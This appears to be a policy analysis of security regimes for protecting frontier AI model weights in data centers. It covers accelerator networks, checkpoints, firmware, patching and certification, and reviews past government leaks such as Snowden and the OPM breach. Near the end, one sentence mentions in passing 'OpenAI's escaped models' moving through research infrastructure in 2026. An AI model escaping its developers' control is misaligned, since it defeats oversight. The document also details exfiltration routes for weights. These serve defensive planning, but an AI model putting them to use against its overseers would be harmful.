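Both documents introduce a limit on how fast weights can leave, because none of the older regimes sets one. BIS let each interface send as much data as its function required, so a busy public service could have a high limit as long as its API was narrow. The SL5 draft instead puts a hard limit on all data leaving the enclave, which is much safer but rules out most large public services. A developer with both kinds of system could sensibly use the SL5 limit for its research cluster and the BIS test for the machines that serve customers.

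The rule would not have stopped the attacker described in the SL5 draft, since FedRAMP High is only an SL4 measure on RAND's scale. But it would probably have made most developers safer, and an ordinary company could have met its conditions with existing equipment and assessors, whereas the SL5 draft calls for chips that nobody sells yet.

An agency that wanted a stronger rule could make the current draft compulsory only after someone had set its missing values, decided which models it covers, and trained the assessors. A firm that certifies cloud services may not know how to test whether an accelerator blocks access from its host.

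## Where the regimes fit machine learning infrastructure poorly

Most government computer security rules suit ordinary servers, which run for years with few repairs and exchange data slowly enough for a firewall to inspect. A training cluster needs repairs every day, its machines exchange more data than any firewall could inspect, and its owner changes the software constantly. The rules are still useful, but a developer has to replace or reinterpret some of them.

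### Two studies of the gaps

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published the first broad comparison, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, in February 2026. The report surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the commercial standards ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and looks for assumptions that fail in AI training. In July, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST draft SP 800-239, compared AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations.

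| | FAI | Guo and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Training centers with one owner and one user | Computing systems for training and for serving users, including shared clusters |
| Leaves out | Public services, shared clusters and other forms of ownership | Buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel, which NIST plans to cover separately |
| Main finding | Common standards were not designed for AI training, though many of their controls still apply | AI data centers face new threats and have no established security standard |
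| Main advice | Write an overlay on SP 800-53's high baseline | Monitor heavily, verify machines in hardware, and require human approval for critical actions |

The think tank's advice is easier to act on because it starts from controls that assessors already know. Guo and Tomlinson don't translate their recommendations into specific controls or set any values, so nobody could certify a data center against the draft. Their example of human approval is meant to keep an unapproved model out of production, and they don't apply it to exporting weights.

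Public comment on the NIST draft closed on September 25, and NIST does not appear to have revised it since. The draft is meant as groundwork for later guidelines. At a July workshop (agenda in NIST 2026), Tomlinson presented a framework for a full data center standard, and a RAND researcher presented a standard for SL3.

FAI also wants a shared vocabulary for incidents such as stolen weights, altered checkpoints and sabotaged training runs, with a response plan for each. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people discussed incidents of this kind. It lists updated response guidelines and new resources for model developers as future work, so developers will have to write their own plans for now.

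### Traffic between accelerators

Standards rely on inspection points, such as a firewall that inspects data as it enters or leaves a network. Most data in a training cluster travels between accelerators and never crosses the network boundary.

If each of the 57,600 accelerators in the example data hall has a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, together they can send about 23 petabits per second. Inspecting all that traffic would take 23,000 firewalls handling a terabit per second each, or 29 per rack. The firewalls would also delay the data, leaving accelerators idle while they wait for it.

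Monitoring software on the servers doesn't help much either. The networks connecting them use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory without involving the operating system. Even a monitor that could see the traffic would struggle to recognize a theft, because accelerators routinely exchange terabytes of data during training and a copy of the weights moving between two machines looks normal. An intruder who controlled one machine could collect a two-terabyte file there in 40 seconds over a single connection.

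SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes a Lava Labs analysis that found accelerator networks are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. The SL5 draft requires encryption between accelerators, which would keep someone who tapped a cable from reading the traffic but would not stop an intruder on one of the machines, because that machine has the keys.

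The best available answer is to control the edge of the cluster strictly and limit which machines can connect to each other inside it. Far less data has to leave the cluster than moves within it, so inspecting and capping traffic is practical at the edge. Inside, some network cards have their own processors and can enforce security rules at full speed, according to the security vendor Akamai. These cards can block forbidden connections, but they can't easily tell stolen weights from ordinary training data on a permitted connection.

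GovCIO's *AWS Summit* reports that Yang Guo, who co-wrote the NIST draft, believes efficient encryption and dividing a supercomputer into zones can improve security without hurting performance. A developer could record these measures as compensating controls for the inspection it can't do. An assessor should accept them only if the cluster does nothing except train models, since every other service gives an intruder another way in.

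### Checkpoints

The number of checkpoints, and so of extra copies of the model, depends on how often the hardware fails. A common rule of thumb sets the best interval between checkpoints at

√(2 × time to save one × average time between failures).

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and the training run is interrupted once a day, the developer should save about every 54 minutes, which produces 2,400 checkpoints in a 90-day run. If the cluster grows until interruptions come every three hours, the interval drops to 19 minutes and the total rises to 6,800. A larger cluster therefore creates more copies of the weights, although most developers delete the older ones.

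CM-12 requires an inventory of these copies, but nobody can keep one by hand when a new copy appears every 19 minutes. FAI finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoint systems or protection against tampering. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

The storage system could do most of this automatically. It would encrypt each checkpoint with a separate key, keep only the latest few checkpoints, and destroy the keys to the rest so that any forgotten copies would be unreadable. The training program would have permission to write checkpoints but could read them only during an approved restart. A cryptographic signature on each file would reveal whether someone had altered it.

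Needing fewer checkpoints would also help. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines recompute only the work lost in a failure. They recommend it to save time and money, but it might also let a developer make complete copies less often.

### Management controllers and firmware

Most data center servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the main operating system, and it can change how the server starts and install new firmware, the low-level software inside hardware components.

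If each server in the example hall has four accelerators, the hall has 14,400 of these controllers on one management network. An intruder who stole an administrator's password or exploited a flaw in the controllers' firmware could take control of all of them. NVIDIA's security team analyzed controller firmware common in modern servers, and the company warns that an intruder can use a compromised controller to stay on every system that controller manages, sometimes undetectably.

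The usual ways of removing an intruder may also fail. Malicious firmware can survive a new operating system and a new disk, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so a developer that erased and reinstalled every server might still not remove the intruder. IAPS adds that weights could leave through the management network, and a cap on the main network would not prevent this.

The high baseline covers only part of the problem. It requires a cryptographic check on firmware before installation (SI-7(15)), but the organization decides which components to check. No baseline includes two other relevant enhancements, which verify the start-up process (SI-7(9)) and protect the firmware that runs it (SI-7(10)).

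FAI recommends putting the management network in "Tier 0", the group of systems that can control everything else. A developer would isolate the network, restrict access to the controllers, vet the companies that supply firmware, and set rules for updates. Requiring two people to approve any firmware update also looks worthwhile, as does giving the management network its own very low bandwidth cap, because temperature readings and restart commands use almost no bandwidth.

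A stronger check would be a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that verifies each piece of software before letting it run. It can detect altered firmware, but it will allow genuine firmware that contains a flaw. Buyers also have limited power to demand better products, because so few companies make the main components.

### Encryption and security features on new chips

Federal systems generally have to use encryption products that NIST has validated. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of the product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results. Validation has often taken more than a year, while NVIDIA aims to release a new generation of accelerators about once a year. A developer that waits for a certificate may not get it until the next chips are on sale.

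Patches cause a similar problem. If the manufacturer fixes a flaw in a validated product, the fixed version may not have a certificate yet, so the operator may have to choose between the patched version and the certified one. CMMC's scoring allows for this by letting a contractor that uses unvalidated encryption get a conditional pass, which isn't available to a contractor with no encryption.

A sensible rule for weights would prioritize patching over validation and allow unvalidated products for a limited time if an outside laboratory has tested them. The developer could also keep its long-term keys in a validated hardware module, which changes less often, and give the accelerators only keys that expire within hours. A flaw in a new chip would then expose the weights on that chip but not the keys to every stored copy. The switch to newer encryption standards in 2027 will make these measures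 more urgent, since many products will need validation at about the same time.

Accelerators also have weaknesses that encryption standards don't address. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a chip may not fully clear its memory between jobs, leaving data for the next user to read. They also cite research in which Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells, made models on graphics chips much less accurate.

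Confidential computing is the most promising defense. The chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the operating system and the data center's staff can't read. But Thiergart and colleagues consider current versions incomplete. Independent researchers also find AI chips hard to study because manufacturers keep the designs secret. Lava Labs says that some data centers accept chips with weaker isolation because shortages keep them from getting the ones they want.

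### Daily repairs

In very large AI data centers, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. The example hall would need about eight repairs a day, and each one brings people and a new part to a machine that holds weights. SP 800-53 has controls for inspecting parts (SR-10) and supervising maintenance staff (MA-5), but they are much harder to follow for eight repairs a day than for a few a month.

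The developer could leave failed machines switched off and repair them together once a week. If each failure disabled a server with four accelerators, about 110 of the 57,600 accelerators, or 0.2 percent, would be out of use on average. The loss could be greater where a whole rack works as one unit. Technicians would then enter on one day a week instead of seven, and a second team could watch all the work.

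A developer could keep replacement parts in locked storage until someone has checked their firmware. Failed parts need as much care, because an accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power but other components may keep data or keys. The developer should destroy those components before returning anything under warranty. Manufacturers may object, and the developer may have to pay more for a contract that permits this.

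Some defective chips produce wrong results without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption, and many of them pass factory tests. A saboteur who altered calculations could cause the same symptoms, so staff might replace the chip and miss the attack. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Google combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to handle such faults. A developer worried about sabotage should also examine a sample of the faulty chips, which few operators otherwise have reason to do.

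### Approval takes longer than a release

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 about four weeks later. Government approvals take much longer than that:

| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Planning, building and accrediting a SCIF | 12 to 24 months or longer |
| A traditional FedRAMP authorization | Often a year or more |
| A contractor's Top Secret clearance | About eight months |
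| Notice to FedRAMP of a change with substantial new risk | About six weeks |
| Time between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | About four weeks |

Authorizing each model separately would be impractical, but an official could authorize the serving system once and let the developer replace the model inside it, because a new weights file on the same machines usually changes the system's security very little. New hardware or a new route out of the cluster would still need a review.

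The code around the model is harder to handle. Suppose a developer makes 50 changes each working day, and a weekly committee meeting has to approve them. At five minutes each, the 250 changes would take nearly 21 hours. The change control rule (CM-3) doesn't require this, because it lets an organization decide which types of change need formal approval. A developer could let automated tests approve routine changes and have people review only those that affect who can read the weights, what runs beside them, or how data leaves. Engineers in a hurry might describe a sensitive change as routine, so the tests should identify sensitive files themselves.

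Continuous assessment applies the same idea to the assessor's work. The developer and the assessor agree on tests that a computer can run every few days or after every change. For a weights store, the tests might ask:

- Can any person's account read the file without a second approval?
- Does the firmware on every server match an approved version?
- Does any outgoing connection exceed its cap?
- Does every recorded read of the file match an approved request or a known program?

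The results go straight to the assessor, who uses the saved time to check whether the tests are any good. Guo and Tomlinson support this approach, arguing that point-in-time assessments don't suit systems whose models and data change so often. NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

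Automated tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for, and a compromised server may report that it is healthy unless separate hardware verifies its state. They also can't detect a listening device in the wall or a technician who is a spy. Continuous assessment is a good replacement for yearly checks of software settings, but people still have to inspect buildings, vet staff and test the defenses by trying to break in.

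Speed also affects whether companies will accept the rules. In a study of American security compliance programs, RAND cautions that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. Automation should help large developers more than small ones, because automated tests take staff to build and maintain.

### Slow patching and AI attackers

When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, work out how to exploit it, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. AI makes developing these attacks faster and cheaper, and also helps attackers find flaws that nobody has disclosed.

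Guo and Tomlinson also warn that AI agents can carry out whole attacks on their own. An attacker with many such agents could try every new flaw against every developer on the day it became public. If a review process holds back the patch for a month, the attacker has that long to exploit the flaw.

Lava Labs ranks slow patching last among its ten risks for AI data centers because operators can easily detect and fix it, and because it is the least likely to cause a catastrophe for customers. AI attackers that cost little to run are a good reason to rank it higher.

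Developers may delay a patch because installing it interrupts a training run, but the interruption costs relatively little. If an accelerator's time is worth $3 an hour, a half-hour restart of the whole example hall costs $86,400. Developers can patch the machines that serve customers in turns, which keeps the service running. A full investigation after a break-in that idles every accelerator for a week would cost about $29 million. FAI warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. A developer should therefore decide in advance who may shut down a cluster, and choose someone who won't be blamed for a late product.

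Some secure designs make fast patching harder. RAND's proposed inference centers use fixed software, which gives attackers less to exploit but would take longer to replace if someone found a flaw. That trade-off is reasonable for a small, formally verified system, but a commercial cluster runs too much unverified software to go months without patches.

### Supercomputers that already do classified work

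The best objection to these arguments is that the government already runs classified work on machines much like AI clusters. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 accelerators and was built for nuclear weapons research. Like AI developers, its operators have to manage fast internal networks, firmware, checkpoints and constant repairs. A developer that says classified rules can't work at this scale has to explain why they work for El Capitan.

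The laboratories' unclassified guidance also suggests that most existing controls fit. NIST wrote a security overlay for supercomputers with staff from Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and other institutions, and published the final version in May (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The overlay starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the earlier draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), lists 288 controls in all, so about four-fifths are unchanged. These include the main boundary protection control (SC-7), though the overlay adds guidance on encrypting data in transit.

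This is fairly strong evidence against replacing SP 800-53 entirely. It is weaker evidence that the controls would protect weights from a state attacker, because the overlay uses the moderate baseline and, like other NIST guidance of its kind, doesn't automatically apply to classified systems. The laboratories' classified machines follow separate, stricter rules.

The comparison fits some commercial clusters much better than others. A training cluster with one owner and no outside customers closely resembles a classified supercomputer. Both run long jobs for a limited group of users, and neither needs a public connection. Such a cluster could adopt many of the laboratories' practices, although relying on cleared staff, as the laboratories do, would exclude most foreign researchers.

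A cluster that serves the public accepts requests from millions of strangers, returns answers immediately and may share hardware with other companies. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that the part of an AI data center that faces the outside world has far more to do and is more exposed than the same part of a supercomputer. A weapons laboratory can check results before they leave the classified network, but a chat service can't hold every answer for review.

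The example hall is only slightly larger than El Capitan, but developers train and run frontier models on clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, and some spread a single training run over several sites. More chips mean more repairs, more checkpoints and more people with access. The laboratories' experience doesn't show whether classified rules would still be workable at several times El Capitan's size.

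The laboratories can also spend months preparing a supercomputer for classified work, because it often stays in service for five years or more. A developer that spent six months doing the same would lose a large part of the time in which its chips were the best available. It could avoid much of the delay by preparing the network, staff and procedures before the chips arrived, as the laboratories do when they replace one machine with another.

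## How well these regimes have kept government secrets

The weapons laboratories' supercomputers show that large clusters can operate under the rules for classified computing, but they don't show that those rules prevent theft. Most of the public evidence on whether the rules prevent theft comes from failures, including one at Los Alamos, which is one of the weapons laboratories.

| Type | Case | Main failure | Loss | Unnoticed for | What changed |
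|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Fuchs and Hall, 1940s | The Americans relied on Britain's vetting of Fuchs | The design of the plutonium bomb | At least four years | Stricter vetting in Britain |
| Insider | Snowden, 2012–13 | One administrator could copy files alone | About 1.5 million documents | Almost 11 months | 40 security measures, including two-person rules |
| Insider | Teixeira, 2022–23 | His unit noticed his snooping but left him his access | More than 40 images of classified material | More than a year | 15 people disciplined |
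| Remote intrusion | Office of Personnel Management, 2014–15 | Users needed only a password | 21.5 million people's background files | 11 months | A new bureau for background checks |
| Supplier | Microsoft's digital escorts, to 2025 | Escorts couldn't judge the work they supervised | None known | About ten years | A ban on China-based staff |
| Paper compliance | The NSA's repairs after Snowden | The agency reported unfinished measures as complete | None traced to it | Up to three years | An audit and new recommendations |

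### Two spies at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, Los Alamos had fences, guards, passes and mail censorship. The physicist Klaus Fuchs arrived in August 1944 with a British team, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. British security officials had an old report that Fuchs was a communist, and he had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. Theodore Hall, a physicist recruited from Harvard at 18, approached the Soviets in October 1944. Neither man knew about the other, so the Soviets could check their accounts against each other.

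In 1945 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied that design. American codebreakers eventually identified Fuchs and Hall from intercepted Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Hall didn't, and prosecutors never charged him, partly because they would have had to reveal the codebreaking in court. The public learned his name only in the 1990s. Britain introduced more thorough background checks, known as positive vetting, in the early 1950s.

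Fuchs and Hall passed on knowledge that fit in a few pages, so their case is a better guide to protecting training methods than to protecting weights. The Americans relied on British vetting of Fuchs, and a developer takes the same risk with both methods and weights when it lets a cloud company vouch for its own technicians.

### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and had passed a polygraph test. As a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, he administered computers on networks closed to the internet. According to the House Intelligence Committee's 2016 report, he began copying files in bulk on July 12, 2012, and had removed about 1.5 million documents by the time he left. The committee was openly hostile to Snowden, but its account of his methods draws on NSA records, and the Pentagon's inspector general gives the same total.

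None of those methods took advanced skill. Snowden used two ordinary download programs that the NSA provided for administrators. He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' drives, and got several coworkers to give him their login details. The NSA logged activity on standard desktop computers, but a different type of workstation let him avoid that logging. His copying set off no alerts because his job included moving large amounts of data. When a fellow administrator asked why he was using so much storage, he had a plausible answer. An engineer whose job includes moving checkpoints between clusters would have the same cover for copying model weights.

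His vetting had been poor too. Investigators who rechecked his background in 2011 never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA, where he had been in trouble, and found no character references beyond his mother and girlfriend.

The committee concluded that fairly simple changes would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. The NSA could have set alerts for misuse of the download programs, disabled removable drives for people who didn't need them, and required two people for any transfer to a removable drive.

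### The NSA's two-person rule

In July 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that administrators would need a second administrator present to access or move important information, and that server rooms would be locked and require a team of two. CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA* reported that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, and Alexander admitted that some of them had only one administrator. Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, compared the plan to the handling of nuclear weapons.

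The rule was one of 40 measures, and in June 2015 the NSA told Congress it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then tested seven and reported in August 2016 that two were in place, two were partly in place and three were not effectively implemented. Two-person control of data centers was partly in place. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

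The NSA had also recorded that it cut the number of users with special privileges in July 2013. The auditors found that the number had kept rising after the agency made those users reapply. Nobody could document the original number because the NSA no longer had the spreadsheet containing it. The number of people authorized to move data with removable drives rose too, although the NSA had also marked that reduction complete.

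The inspector general chose these seven measures because they seemed the riskiest, so the results don't show how well the other 33 worked. The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time. That is a fair point for an agency with 15,000 sites, but it would be a weaker excuse for a developer with ten.

### The clearance files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, held the background files of people who had applied for security clearances. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), intruders had been in its network since at least July 2012. OPM learned of one in March 2014 and watched for two months as the intruder copied technical documents about the systems that held the files. On May 7 another intruder got in with a contractor's login. On May 27 OPM expelled the intruder it had been watching,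 but it didn't know about the other.

The remaining intruder took the background files in July and August, personnel records in December, and fingerprints around March 2015. OPM found the intruder that April, after a contractor noticed suspicious traffic to a website registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name. eWEEK reported the total losses as background files on 21.5 million people, at least 4.2 million personnel files, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

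OPM lacked basic security controls. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that 99 percent of users needed only a password to log in. Congressional investigators thought that also requiring an identity card could have significantly delayed the theft or reduced the damage. Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model* reports that the agency had also failed to keep its systems' authorizations current, despite years of warnings from its inspector general. Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* reports that the committee's Democrats put more blame on weak security requirements for contractors. Both explanations fit the breach, since the intruder used a contractor's login that a second login factor might have made useless.

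The government later moved background investigations to a new bureau and then to DCSA, the agency that now clears companies.

Detection speed matters for any developer that relies on a cap on outgoing data. The intruder who took the background files was in OPM's network for 343 days, long enough to copy a two-terabyte weights file almost twice at one megabit per second. A frontier developer should notice an intruder sooner than OPM did, but the NSA, which specializes in spying on other countries' networks, took almost as long to notice Snowden. To make the theft take 343 days, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 540 kilobits per second.

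### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a young airman, maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He had a Top Secret clearance and worked in a secure facility. From about early 2022 he shared classified information, including documents on the war in Ukraine, with a chat group on Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he was accused of sharing more than 40 classified images.

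Teixeira's colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need for his job, and his supervisors told him to stop but didn't take away his access. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in the unit knew of as many as four such incidents, that some had deliberately not reported everything they knew, and that nobody monitored what the night shift printed. But there was no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was posting the material.

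The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and gave the group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Teixeira was later sentenced to 15 years in prison. His case shows a weakness of insider threat programs, which depend on people reporting a colleague they see every day. A developer would do better to suspend access automatically after a first incident and require a supervisor to justify restoring it.

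### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Because the department restricts who may handle sensitive data, the engineers gave instructions to "digital escorts", US citizens with clearances, who entered the commands. This was in effect a two-person rule, but the escorts often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful.

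The arrangement lasted about a decade without Pentagon officials noticing. ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department, and it doesn't mention engineers in China or any other foreign country. Microsoft says it did disclose the practice. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other federal agencies.

ProPublica's investigation of Microsoft's use of China-based engineers on Pentagon systems described a weakness, not a known theft. Microsoft has stopped using those engineers for this work. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned all its cloud vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The records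 will help only if someone who understands the recorded commands reviews them.

### What a list of failures can show

Failures become public more often than successes. An agency that catches a spy early has good reason to keep quiet, and a foreign service that gives up on a well-protected network doesn't announce it. But the worst failures may be missing from the list too, because nobody has discovered them or because governments are keeping them secret, as they did for decades with Hall's spying.

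The number of known failures is weak evidence of how well the rules work. Suppose the public learns of five serious thefts in a decade. The rules might have stopped 95 of 100 attempts, or there might have been only five attempts, all successful. Nobody can compare the result with that of a government that has the same secrets and enemies but no rules.

Most of these thefts also involved documents, which are useful individually, so the NSA would still have suffered great damage if it had stopped Snowden halfway through his copying. Half a weights file is probably of little use, so an AI developer has until the copying finishes to stop the thief.

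The large size of a weights file is a real obstacle to theft only if the developer also controls removable drives and outgoing connections. If Snowden's documents averaged one megabyte, he took 1.5 terabytes. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took material home for about 20 years and was still doing so three years after the NSA began repairing its security. When the FBI searched his property in August 2016, it seized some 50 terabytes of data, part of it classified. That is about 25 times the size of a two-terabyte weights file.

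### Evidence that the rules raise attackers' costs

Hackers took OPM's data over the internet, using a stolen login on an unclassified network. At Los Alamos, the NSA and Teixeira's unit, people who already had access took the secrets out. One would expect this if clearances, guards and isolated networks block the easier methods and force a foreign service to recruit someone inside. Recruitment takes longer, works on fewer targets and risks exposing the recruiters.

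The comparison is imperfect because agencies are more likely to conceal a break-in on a classified network than one that affects millions of employees. Isolation can also fail, as it did in 2008, when malicious software from a flash drive spread to the US military's classified networks. Still, classified networks rule out the simplest forms of remote theft through a stolen password, which is much easier for a spy to attempt than breaching an isolated network.

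The other argument for the rules is that missing controls did more to cause these losses than the controls in force. The NSA didn't require two people for transfers to removable drives, and OPM didn't require a second login factor, so neither case shows that those controls fail when used. But both agencies left gaps open for years, even though they had stronger legal duties than a private developer that adopts the rules voluntarily. A developer should judge a rule partly by how likely its staff are to keep following it.

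### Why certification is weak evidence of security

A certificate depends on what the organization tells its assessor. Microsoft's security plan, for example, left out the engineers in China. The NSA marked security measures as complete before they worked, although it had strong reasons to want them to work. Defense contractors doubted their own record-high CMMC scores in 2026.

A certificate can also be accurate but cover the wrong systems. For example, ChatGPT's FedRAMP listing was little evidence that the research infrastructure OpenAI's escaped models moved through in 2026 was secure.

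A missing security certificate can be a useful warning, even if a valid one proves little. The best example is the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), whose lapsed authorizations were a public sign of neglect before anyone knew about the theft of its records. Certification also makes someone write down how the system is supposed to work, which gives later auditors something to test.

The NSA's auditors learned most when they compared the agency's reports with what they found at its sites. They tried to open server racks, checked whether the new login controls blocked unauthorized users, and asked for the numbers behind the claimed reductions. A developer could commission similar tests of its weights storage every few months. In one test, an administrator could try to export a dummy file without a second person's approval.
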